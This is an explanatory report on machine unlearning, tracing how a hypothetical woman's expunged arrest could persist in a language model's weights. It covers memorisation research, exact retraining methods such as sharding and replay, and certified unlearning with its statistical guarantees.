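# What it means, legally and technically, for an AI model to have forgotten something

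## What a model keeps of its training data, and what people ask it to forget

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns to write by processing enormous amounts of text, most of it from the public web. Some of that text concerns private people, some belongs to authors who never agreed to its use, and some the developer had no right to hold. Machine unlearning is the branch of computer science that tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) dates policy interest in unlearning to around 2016, when people began to propose it as a way for developers to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

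There is no settled definition of when a model has forgotten something. The strictest definition requires the model to match the retraining baseline, which is the model that would have resulted from training on everything except the data to be forgotten. A looser definition requires a proof that the model is statistically close to that baseline. Under the behavioural definition, which doesn't use the baseline, a model has forgotten information when specified tests can no longer extract it.

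In criminal law, expungement is a legal order to destroy a criminal record or to treat the event as if it had not occurred, while sealing closes the record to the public but keeps it for listed users. Rips (2023) compared juvenile expungement laws across all fifty US states and found that they differ greatly in how far they lead to records being destroyed. *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025) reports that one in three American adults has a criminal record, and that around half of the states must now suppress eligible records without a request.

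In an invented case, police in an American town arrested Joan Pruitt outside a pharmacy for shoplifting. Prosecutors dropped the charge, and years later a judge expunged the arrest. By then 40 web pages had reported the arrest: the local paper's story, rewrites on other news sites, a mugshot gallery, and some forum threads. An AI developer scraped all 40 and trained a model on them.

### How text becomes weights

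The model consists of code and a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how it responds. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial counterparts, describes how, in the main phase of training, software cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

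Suppose the training run reaches the sentence "Police arrested Joan Pruitt outside a pharmacy." Given everything up to "a", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and "pharmacy" gets, say, 1 percent. The training program then calculates, for each weight, which small change would have made "pharmacy" more probable, and shifts the weights a little that way. In symbols:

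θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ; B)

Here θ is the model's weights, B is the current batch of text, L measures how badly the model predicted that batch, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient, ∇L, is the list of calculated directions, one per weight.

The formula shows why nobody can simply subtract Joan's pages after training. A step can change weights throughout the model, and it combines her page with the rest of the batch. The gradient also depends on θ, the weights left by all earlier steps. Without her page, the next step would have started from slightly different weights and computed a slightly different change, and so would every step after it.

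OpenAI gave the Canadian investigators much the same explanation, saying that the influence of a data point is "diffused and compounded" across the weights and that no index records which data changed which weight. The company has an obvious interest in calling deletion infeasible, but CNIL, the French data protection authority, agrees with it on this point. Its AI guidance in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) describes each item's contribution as "diffuse" and treats methods for tracing it as unfinished research.

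### Memorisation and general learning

Most of what a model keeps from training is general learning that has nothing to do with Joan Pruitt. Her 40 pages, along with millions of others, teach the model how crime reports read and that arrests come before charges. Memorisation happens when the weights store particular training examples closely enough that someone can extract them.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses compression to separate memorisation from generalisation. The method encodes a text using a reference model that captures the language in general, then encodes it again using both the reference model and the trained model. The number of bits saved the second time is how much the trained model has memorised about that text. Looking at output alone can mislead, because a model that prints all 31 digits of 2 to the power 100 may have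 seen the number in training or may have calculated it.

*How much do language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. It measured only small models, none above 1.5 billion weights. If the figure carries over to the 8-billion-weight model the paper mentions, which was trained on about 7 terabytes of text, that model could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one two-thousandth of its training text. So the claim in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models keep no copies of their training data is about right for the average page.

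It is wrong for some pages. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reprints part of an earlier experiment in which the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and his colleagues extracted the whole first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights.

Repetition probably explains much of the difference. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tried to extract email addresses from models trained on the Enron corpus, a public collection of a failed energy company's emails. Extraction worked better on larger models and for information repeated more often in the training data. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that the danger of word-for-word reproduction is overstated, especially for text that occurred fewer than four times, though Joan's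 40 pages are well above that number.

The closest experiment to Joan's situation is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). It inserted invented biographies into the training text of models with 1 or 8 billion weights, some once and others 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. At 16 copies, an attacker whose prompt supplied most of the other facts could get a missing personal detail out of an 8-billion-weight model with close to 100 percent accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. Training on five times as much text weakened the effect, and in a smaller model, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training were gone by the end. Commercial developers use far more text, which ought to help Joan, but their models also tend to be larger, and in *Hubble* the larger model memorised from fewer copies.

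When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases instead of identical copies, the models still produced the details, and at high repetition the larger model recalled them better when given only the name. A model could therefore memorise a person's story even if other news sites had rewritten it. They also found that a model may memorise one fact from a document and miss another, so it could retain Joan's arrest but not the fact that the charge was dropped. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work in which models assemble memories from partly overlapping texts. In that case, what the model holds about Joan does not come from any single page.

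Cooper distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. A model may never output some of the text it has memorised, and it can output matching text without having memorised it, as when a chatbot copies a sentence from the prompt. Researchers therefore require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they treat it as evidence of memorisation. That threshold suits novels, but it misses short statements about people, such as "Police arrested Joan Pruitt for shoplifting", whose six words could be enough for an employer to reject her.

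### The dataset, the model and the system around it

Those six words can reach the employer in more than one way. The training dataset is the stored text. The model is the code and its weights. The system is everything the developer builds around the model: filters on questions and answers, a web search tool, and perhaps a database the software fetches documents from. Erasing the arrest from one of these does not change the others.

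CNIL warns that people may believe a model contains their data when a web search or an attached database supplied it. If the chatbot searches for Joan's name and finds the mugshot gallery still online, its answer comes from that page rather than the model's weights, so even the most thorough unlearning would not change it.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that OpenAI keeps the raw text it scraped, which probably includes pages that their owners have since removed or corrected. If the local paper takes its story down, the developer may still hold a copy for the next training run. A training dataset also doesn't show what a given model holds. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may fail to memorise an item in its training data and may infer or invent things the data never contained, so any assessment has to start from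 the model itself.

In practice, developers mostly change the system around the model. OpenAI told the Canadian investigators that it answers deletion requests by blocking a person's verified details from ChatGPT's outputs and filtering them out of future training. Neither step changes the existing model's weights. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* also offers to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. This is suppression, which keeps information out of a model's answers without removing its trace from the weights.

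Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise the information it suppresses. A blocklist with Joan's name on it is therefore another record about her. CNIL prefers general rules against outputting personal data, partly because a blocklist can change the pattern of a system's answers enough to reveal who objected.

### Four kinds of request

Removal in the strict sense requires a forget set, which is the exact list of training examples whose effect on the model should be erased. The subject of the request determines whether anyone can compile that list.

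An unlawfully obtained dataset is the easiest to specify. If a company collected a million photographs without the consent it needed, those photographs are the forget set. But a developer that merged the files into a larger collection without recording their source may be unable to pick them out again, and CNIL does not read the GDPR as requiring a record of every web address.

A copyrighted novel may be a single file, but reviews and fan sites quote long passages from it, and the owner may care more about a character than the text. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. A developer could remove every copyrighted image of him it finds and still have photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also ruin much else.

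What the owner needs also depends on unsettled law. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges in two US cases found that training can be fair use, a defence to infringement, though the plaintiffs had not shown substantial extraction. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy, a ruling that was under appeal as of January 2026. If that view holds, filtering the model's answers would leave the infringing copy in the model.

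A request about a person can list specific documents or cover everything about that person. Joan's 40 web addresses make a precise forget set, but "everything about Joan Pruitt" does not, because it might include a court calendar that gives only her initials and has to exclude every other Joan Pruitt. Research papers shift from one kind of forget set to the other. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) first defines the forget set as part of the training dataset, then takes requests that name entities and redefines the forget set as the model's knowledge about them. The change matters because a developer can delete pages from a dataset and train again, but cannot delete "knowledge about Joan" from a dataset, since that phrase describes the model after training.

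No one can write down a complete forget set for dangerous knowledge. A developer can remove a particular paper on designing viruses from the training data, but a model may still piece together how to synthesise a toxic molecule from patterns spread across ordinary chemistry. So researchers tend to use tests such as WMDP, which has multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cybersecurity hazards, and look for a lower score.

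Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* that "unlearning" should refer only to requests with a precisely specified forget set, where the result can be judged against a model retrained without that data. They would use words like "suppression" or "editing" for the rest. They have a point. If a company says it has "unlearned" a dataset, someone could, at great expense, retrain a model without the dataset and compare the two. There is no agreed model to use for that comparison when the company says it has "unlearned" weapons knowledge.

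### What Joan Pruitt might want

She might want the developer to delete the pages from its dataset. That would keep them out of the next model, unless the scraper collects them again, but it would not change the current one.

She might want the weights changed so that the model no longer holds any information about the arrest. Developers say they cannot do this for one person without retraining the model. Changing the weights would matter most if they were public, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters.

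Or she might settle for a model that doesn't reveal an arrest when an employer types her name. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts this result on the lowest of three levels, below weakened traces inside the model and equivalence to a model trained without the data, because a determined questioner may still recover what the weights hold. It places most gradient-based unlearning methods on that level too. That may be enough against an employer who asks one casual question, provided web search doesn't turn up the story. New America's older commentary, *There's No Such Thing as Expunging a Criminal Record Anymore*, asks what the promise of sealing a record is worth while anyone can still find it online.

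Whichever Joan chooses, she will probably have to help find the data. CNIL suggests a developer may ask people for the addresses of the pages concerned, or for the prompts that make the model output their information. Joan would have to send the company a list of 40 reports of an arrest that the law now treats as if it never happened.

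## Forgetting as retraining without the data

Suppose Joan Pruitt sends her list. The developer deletes the 40 pages from its dataset, trains a new model from scratch on the rest, and throws the old model away. The new model learned nothing from those 40 pages, because the training program never processed them. This is the retraining baseline, which is easy to understand but very expensive to produce. An exact unlearning procedure gives the same result, preferably without repeating all the training.

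### Why the definition is about probabilities

"The same result" cannot mean the same weights, because training is partly random. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that the program starts from random weights and draws its batches of data at random, and that processors working in parallel may finish in a different order each time. A developer that trains twice on the same data will normally get two different models. Training without Joan's pages could therefore produce a range of models, some more probable than others, rather than a single model to match.

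The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and D \ F the data with the forget set taken out. Exact unlearning requires that

Unlearn(Train(D), F) ~ Train(D \ F)

where "~" means "has the same probability distribution as". In the version that Yoon and colleagues give, this must hold for every dataset and every forget set.

Suppose training without Joan's pages could produce only three models: A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. An exact procedure would have to return A, B and C in those proportions. A procedure that always returns A is not exact, even though retraining could produce A. Real training has vastly more possible outcomes, but the condition is the same.

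Nobody can check that condition by looking at one finished model. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data may have different weights, and that identical weights may come from different data. The weights therefore don't show whether the developer retrained without the deleted data or took a shortcut. Exactness depends on the procedure used to produce the model, which is one reason it is hard to prove that a company retrained.

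The standard is also absolute. Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy, a technique that limits how far any one example can affect a model, because the limit is always above zero. At zero, the model could not learn from anyone. (Certified unlearning accepts a small difference from the baseline.)

### From counts to shards

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) credits the term "unlearning" to Cao and Yang, who in 2015 imagined systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". In Cao and Yang's method, as *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes it, the model is computed from a small number of sums over the data, rather than from the data directly. A simple spam filter, for example, counts how many spam messages contain the word "prize", how many contain "invoice", and so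 on, and computes its predictions from those counts. To forget one message, the developer subtracts it from the counts and recomputes, which gives exactly the filter that would have existed without the message.

This works because the developer decides which sums to take before learning starts. A neural network's calculations can't be listed in advance in this way, because each one depends on the weights from all the earlier steps. *Lightweight machine unlearning in neural network* (2021) concludes that Cao and Yang's method can hardly work for neural networks, and Bourtoule and colleagues reject it for the same reason.

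"Machine Unlearning" proposes a training method called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), in which each page can affect only a small part of the system. The developer splits the data at random into, say, 20 shards, with each page in only one of them. It then trains a separate model on each shard and lets no information pass between the models. To answer a question, all 20 models make a prediction, and the system uses the majority's choice. The developer must not fit the voting rule to the training data, or it would have to unlearn that too.

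When someone asks for a page to be forgotten, the developer deletes it from the shard that contains it and retrains only that shard's model. The other 19 models were not trained on the page. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in stages, called slices, and saves the weights before each one, so it can restart from the last save before the page was added. For a single page, this cuts the retraining by at most a third on average, and the developer has to store all the saved weights.

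With 20 shards, and leaving slices aside, one page costs 1/20 of a full retraining, or 5 percent. Joan has 40 pages. The chance that a given shard escapes any one of them is 19/20, and the chance that it escapes all 40 is 19/20 multiplied by itself 40 times, about 13 percent. So the share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/20)^40 ≈ 0.87

That is about 17 of the 20 shards, or 87 percent of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. This assumes that the developer handles the 40 pages together. If it retrained after each page instead, the total would be 40 times 5 percent, or two full retrainings.

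The experiments gave similar results. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 39 requests, almost exactly Joan's number, using 20 shards and 50 slices. SISA was only 1.36 times faster than retraining from scratch. It also reduced accuracy by 19 percentage points, even when a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the top five, because each model had learned from only a twentieth of the photographs, too few for a hard task. On a simpler task using shopping records, SISA processed 8 requests 4.6 times faster than retraining and lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy.

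Bourtoule and colleagues found that the time savings disappear once requests exceed about three times the number of shards, or 60 requests for 20 shards. Joan alone accounts for two-thirds of that. They argue that deletion requests are rare, citing research on actual requests that found about one per million items of data. But at that rate, a model trained on a billion web pages would face 1,000 requests. To stay within the limit, its developer would need more than 330 shards, each with a weaker model.

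If all 40 of Joan's pages had been in one shard, forgetting them would take 5 percent of the computation needed for a full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data of people who are likely to ask for deletion, but here the developer would have to work out that 40 scraped pages concern the same woman before she has complained.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA is exact when people choose what to delete without regard to the published model. That assumption fails if Joan asks for deletion because the chatbot brought up her arrest. The chatbot's answers depend partly on how the pages were randomly split into shards, so requests that react to those answers depend on the split too, and the remaining pages are no longer a fresh random split. The paper proposes fixing this by drawing the shards independently of one another.

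### How far exact methods reach in language models

Sharding is poorly suited to large language models. A developer would have to train and store 20 models, and run all 20 for every answer. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey, using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves more models to train and maintain. A developer also cannot add shards to a model it has already trained. For models with billions or trillions of weights, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes even partial retraining as prohibitively expensive.

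One way around this is to leave the large model unchanged and divide only the training that follows. Bourtoule and colleagues tried an early version with images, starting from a model already trained on ImageNet and using SISA only for further training on a smaller dataset. This brought the loss of accuracy below 1 point on the lenient measure. Newer systems adapt the approach to language models by confining private data to small add-on components or separate prompts. Forgetting is exact for the data confined this way, but pages used to train the large model stay in it. Joan's pages are among them, since the developer scraped them from the web along with everything else.

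*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that replays the training run instead of dividing it. For every small batch, the training program logs the examples, their order, the random seed and the step size. It also saves the full training state at intervals. To remove a page, the developer loads the last save from before the page first appeared and repeats the rest of the run exactly, except for replacing the page with a blank that has no effect on the weights.

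Replay worked in a test on Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. Abdullah X used it to remove a random 5 percent of the examples from a short stretch of extra training. All 2,775,208,960 weights matched, bit for bit, those of a separate run that had also neutralised the same examples. The test did not cover the model's original training, and the extra training ran on only one graphics processor. Abdullah X did not test runs spread over several processors, which is how developers train large models. The method also cannot be used on a model unless its developer kept the logs and saves from the start.

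The replay also saved almost no time, taking 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183 for the original run. A replay has to start before the earliest forgotten example, and when the examples are scattered at random, one is nearly always close to the beginning. Forgetting a single randomly placed page means repeating half the run on average. For m pages in a run that processes each page once, the expected share of the run to repeat is about m/(m + 1).

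| Pages to forget, scattered at random | SISA with 20 shards, no slices | Replay from an ideally placed save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 91% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 40 | 87% | 98% |
| 60 | 95% | 98% |

*Share of a full training run that the developer must repeat, from the formulas of Bourtoule and colleagues and Abdullah X.*

Pages used late in training take less retraining to remove. In a smaller model, removing a block of examples from late in the run meant repeating only 41 percent of the run. A developer could therefore leave the riskiest pages until last, although the *Hubble* experiments found that models tended to forget what they were trained on early.

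*Unlearning at Scale* also shows that "the model trained without these pages" is ambiguous. Abdullah X removed the same examples in three ways: by replacing them with blanks, by dropping them and leaving their batches smaller, and by repacking the remaining examples into full batches. All three runs used the same remaining data, but the other two ended with different weights from the run with blanks. The definition still works if "Train" refers to one fully specified procedure, including its random choices. A company that promises to match the retraining baseline has to say which procedure it means.

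Because retraining a model without the data takes so much computation, most developers and researchers use approximate methods, which adjust the existing model. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) timed several of these methods on small image models. On one dataset, retraining took 701 seconds, the paper's own method took 60, and the fastest other method took under 8. The timings are rough because other jobs were running on the same processor, but a gap of ten to a hundred times is too large to be explained by that.

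### What a retrained model may still know

If the developer did pay for a full retraining, Joan would have a guarantee about the pages on her list, and only those.

Triantafillou and colleagues measure memorisation by comparing how often a model gets an example right when trained with that example and when trained without it. Suppose the original model completes "Police arrested Joan Pruitt for" with "shoplifting" 90 percent of the time. If it were retrained without the local paper's story, the figure might be 89 percent, since 39 other pages report the same thing. By this measure the model has barely memorised the story, and the same is true of each of the other pages individually. Removing all 40 might lower the figure to 1 percent.

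So retraining from an incomplete list could achieve very little. In *Hubble*, a well-informed attacker needed 16 copies. If Joan overlooks that many of the 40 reports, the developer could retrain at enormous expense and the arrest could still be in the model.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested this directly. They built image datasets in which each target picture had several slightly altered versions, retrained models from scratch without the target, and then tried to reconstruct it from the weights. Even retraining did not fully remove the target's influence, because the altered versions preserved some of it. Retraining language models was impractical, so they used approximate methods with paraphrased questions and answers, and found that many of the answers meant to be forgotten survived.

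Under the original, formal definition of unlearning, retraining without the listed examples counts as success, whatever the model can still do afterwards. Xu and colleagues therefore seem to misstate their result when they conclude that retraining can fail to meet this definition. Their experiment shows that the definition is narrower than people expect when they hear the word "forget".

Even a perfect search for Joan's name might not be enough. A police log might record the arrest of "a woman, 34" outside the pharmacy on Main Street, and a forum post might say that Joan P. lost her job over "that pharmacy business". Neither page would appear on a list of reports about Joan Pruitt, but a model trained on both could connect them.

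### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different goals. They use "untraining" for removing the effect of the specific examples in a forget set, and would reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent. The baseline for untraining is a model trained without the forget set, whereas unlearning is compared with a model trained without any example of the concept, including those outside the forget set.

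They illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. The remaining data has plenty of other circles but few other stars, so after perfect untraining the model still recognises the two forgotten circles but gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning, it recognises neither circles nor stars. The two goals coincide if the forget set includes every example of the concept. In Joan's case, that would require her 40 pages to be everything the dataset contains about the arrest.

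The distinction affects which methods work. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on removing corrupted training data, in which algorithms designed for a complete list of the bad examples failed catastrophically when researchers gave them only part of it. An algorithm that is good at untraining can therefore be useless to someone who has found only half of her pages.

They acknowledge that their definition of unlearning has a gap, because some abilities do not come from any particular subset of the data. Their example is edge detection in images, which a model could learn from almost any photograph, so no one can say which pictures to leave out of the baseline.

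Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". A law or court order that required a company to make a model "unlearn" something, without defining the term, would therefore be ambiguous, and the company could comply in one sense without changing the model's answers. In this report, "exact unlearning" has the narrower meaning.

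Yoon and colleagues illustrate an advantage of that narrower meaning with an example about mathematics. A company trains a model on worked solutions it had no right to use. If a test uses only questions from that dataset, the company can pass by blocking the answers, while the model keeps the general reasoning skill it gained from the solutions. Under the retraining baseline, the model must lose that skill too, unless it would have acquired it from the remaining data. This seems about right for an unlawfully obtained dataset, since the company loses only what it gained from the data. It fits Joan less well, because she cares about what an employer finds out, largely regardless of which page the model learned it from.

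### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Defining forgetting as retraining without the data works worst for dangerous knowledge, because a model trained without the relevant material can still have the skill. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, because it was going to publish the weights. On the company's in-house hacking test, the released model still solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with the material and 33.3 percent for the predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

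*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the tasks involved recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose.

Between K3 and the unfiltered version, the score rose by 57 points. With the cyberattack material removed, it still rose by 48, so more than four-fifths of the improvement did not depend on that material. Maier attributes the ability to broad training in programming. Moonshot had kept the general coding tasks, and a model that becomes much better at finding and fixing faults in software will probably become better at exploiting them too.

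This was not a full retraining baseline, because Moonshot filtered the data only for the later stages of training. Its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that the company gave the existing model further training. The filter may have missed some cyberattack material, and K3 itself may already have learned from such material. Retraining K3 from scratch without that material might have lowered the score further. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as the largest model on which Abdullah X demonstrated exact deletion.

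Still, the comparison is between models of the same kind trained with and without chosen data, which is close to what exact unlearning would produce for the later stages of training. If the forget set is the cyberattack data from those stages, a model may have forgotten all of it and still solve 81 percent of the hacking tasks.

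## Forgetting as statistical closeness to a retrained model

With certified unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing model and proves that the result is statistically close to the retraining baseline. The developer also chooses how close it must be, and the guarantee's value to Joan Pruitt depends mostly on that choice.

### The definition as a limit on an observer

The usual definition comes from Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, who adapted it from differential privacy. Let T be any set of possible models. An unlearning procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every such set,

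P(Unlearn(Train(D), F) is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(D \ F) is in T) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. Guo and colleagues wrote it for a single deleted example. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, extend it to a whole forget set.

If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. In the earlier example, retraining produced model A 50 percent of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so a certified procedure could return A from 45 to 55 percent of the time. δ is a small allowance for cases where the bound on the ratio fails, and Guo and colleagues set it at one in 10,000.

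Suppose an observer receives a model and must say, using any test, whether the developer retrained it without Joan's pages or trained it on them and then unlearned them. Let T be the set of models the observer would call "unlearned", and suppose the false-alarm rate, the share of retrained models that fall in T, is 1 percent. If δ = 0, the definition implies that the observer can detect at most e^ε × 1 percent of unlearned models, which is 2.7 percent at ε = 1 and 20.1 percent at ε = 3.

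At ε = 5, the same calculation gives 148 percent, which sets no limit because a detection rate can't exceed 100 percent. The swapped inequality does set one. Since the observer clears 99 percent of retrained models, it must also clear at least 0.99 × e^−5, or about 0.7 percent, of unlearned models. The observer could therefore catch up to 99.3 percent of them.

| ε | Largest share of unlearned models an observer can detect |
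|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

*With δ = 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.*

The same arithmetic also applies to an employer who types Joan's name into the model. Let T be the set of models that mention the arrest in response, and suppose 1 in 100 retrained models would do so, perhaps because of a page she missed. At ε = 1, at most 2.7 in 100 unlearned models would mention it, but at ε = 5, nearly all of them could.

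### Who chooses ε

The mathematics doesn't determine what ε should be. At ε = 1 the observer is close to guessing, and at ε = 5 the observer might almost always be right, yet a company could truthfully describe both models as certified. Guo and colleagues used ε = 1 in several of their main experiments, and *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) used 0.1. Both values are researchers' conventions and were not based on what someone like Joan is owed.

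The percentages are upper limits, and a real observer may do far worse because the proofs tend to overestimate how much of a trace remains. But a regulator who relies on the proof knows only the upper limit.

A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate or forces the developer to retrain more often. So whoever sets ε decides how much accuracy everyone else should give up to protect the people who asked for deletion. That is a policy choice, and a law that required only "certified unlearning" would leave it to the developer.

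### Certified removal, step by step

Requiring the unlearned model's weights to be close to the retrained model's is not enough, because even a small difference can reveal the deleted example. Guo and colleagues show this with a case in which each training example affects one weight that no other example affects. Retraining without an example leaves its weight at exactly zero. If an approximate method leaves the weight at 0.001 instead, the two models are almost identical, but anyone who looks at that weight can tell that the example was in the training data.

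The paper's method is for linear classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a weight, add the results and answer yes or no based on the total. Training such a model is like finding the lowest point of a bowl, where height is the prediction error plus a penalty for large weights.

Before anyone asks for a deletion, the developer has to draw a random vector b and add the term b·w to the training objective, where w is the model's weights. This randomly shifts the objective's lowest point slightly away from where the data alone would put it.

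When a deletion request arrives, the developer makes a corrective update. At the lowest point, the pulls of all the training examples balance, and taking one example away upsets the balance. The update estimates where the new lowest point is:

w_new = w + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the pull of the deleted example and H is the bowl's curvature, calculated on the remaining data. If the curvature is the same everywhere, as it is when the model minimises squared errors, the update reaches the new lowest point exactly and the method needs no noise. In logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, the curvature varies, so the update misses that point slightly.

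The error in the unlearning update leaves a small slope in the loss at the new weights. The slope's direction could reveal something about the deleted example, but the random tilt added to the loss during training hides it. An observer who knows the remaining data could explain the same weights either as imperfect unlearning with one tilt or as perfect retraining with a slightly different tilt. If the developer drew the tilt from a wide enough range, the two explanations are nearly equally likely, and Guo and colleagues prove that their likelihoods differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

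Each deletion adds to the possible leftover slope, so the developer keeps a running total. When the total exceeds a budget, the developer must retrain from scratch with a new tilt. The budget is proportional to ε, so doubling ε lets the developer go roughly twice as long before retraining.

Joan's 40 pages use up the budget faster if the developer removes them together, because a batch update calculates the curvature only once. In the worst case, the error bound for a batch grows with the square of its size, so the bound for 40 pages is about 1,600 times the bound for one page, compared with 40 times if the developer removes them one by one. With SISA, removing the pages together took less computation than removing them separately.

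Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise scenes in a million photographs, using features from a large network that others had trained on public images. With ε = 1, the classifiers could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining, and each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 percent. In a separate test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed much larger corrections than typical ones, which suggests that forgetting unusual people may require the largest corrections.

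The method also works poorly when a model has many weights relative to its training examples. In simulations of such models, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* found that a single corrective update needed so much noise that the noise damaged what the model should have kept. Two updates in a row left a smaller error and needed much less noise.

### Why neural networks are harder

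These proofs depend on the bowl having a single lowest point. Retraining without one example then leads to a point nearby, and the developer can calculate a limit on how far away it is. A neural network's training objective is more like a mountain range with many valleys. Removing one page could send retraining into a different valley, and a corrective update based only on the local slope and curvature would not account for that. The calculation is also far too large, because H would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights.

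Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) report in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that most theory still covers simple objectives and models with few weights, and that the certifiability of most unlearning methods remains "poorly understood".

Koloskova and colleagues' procedure avoids assumptions about the training objective. It first shrinks the model's weights, if necessary, to within a fixed distance of zero, which limits how far the original model can be from a retrained model shrunk the same way. The developer then trains the model further on the remaining data, limiting the size of each step and adding random noise to the weights each time. These steps never use the forget set, so they add no information about it, and the noise gradually masks any initial difference between the two models.

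The amount of noise required can ruin a model's accuracy. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, ran the procedure on a small image model that was 88 percent accurate at sorting pictures into ten categories. Accuracy fell below 20 percent and did not recover after 300 further training steps. The certificate was still valid, because it compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. If the noise ruins both models, they are still statistically close.

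Dolgova and Stich also explain why better tuning may not be enough. The standard proof holds for any starting weights, including random ones. Suppose the procedure could turn the original model into a good unlearned model in 1,000 steps. Starting from random weights, it would have to produce a statistically similar result, so it would also train a good model from scratch in 1,000 steps. A procedure certified this way therefore cannot guarantee a good model much faster than retraining.

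Their remedy is to add noise to one block of weights at a time and to replace the worst-case starting distance with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. On two small image datasets, this prevented most of the loss of accuracy. But the certificate now depends on the estimate being right, and the developer cannot measure the distance without retraining. Dolgova and Stich acknowledge that certified methods remain hard to scale to very large models.

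### Protection in advance

Differential privacy gives a related guarantee before anyone asks for deletion. It requires that, for any single example x,

P(Train(D) is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(Train(D \ x) is in T) + δ

and the reverse. This is the definition of certified removal with the unlearning step left out. As Guo and colleagues point out, a developer that trains this way can respond to a deletion request by doing nothing to the model, and the result still counts as certified removal.

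If no single page could noticeably affect the model, there is nothing to undo when one page is removed, but Joan has 40 pages. To make a differentially private model cover ten removals, Guo and colleagues trained it with a tenth of the ε. By the same rule, covering all 40 pages at ε = 1 would mean training with ε = 0.025.

Training at such low values of ε greatly reduces accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, with ε at about 0.1 and an allowance for ten removals, a network trained entirely with differential privacy identified only 22.7 percent of the digits correctly. Guo and colleagues reached 71.2 percent by using differential privacy for most of the network and certified removal for its last layer.

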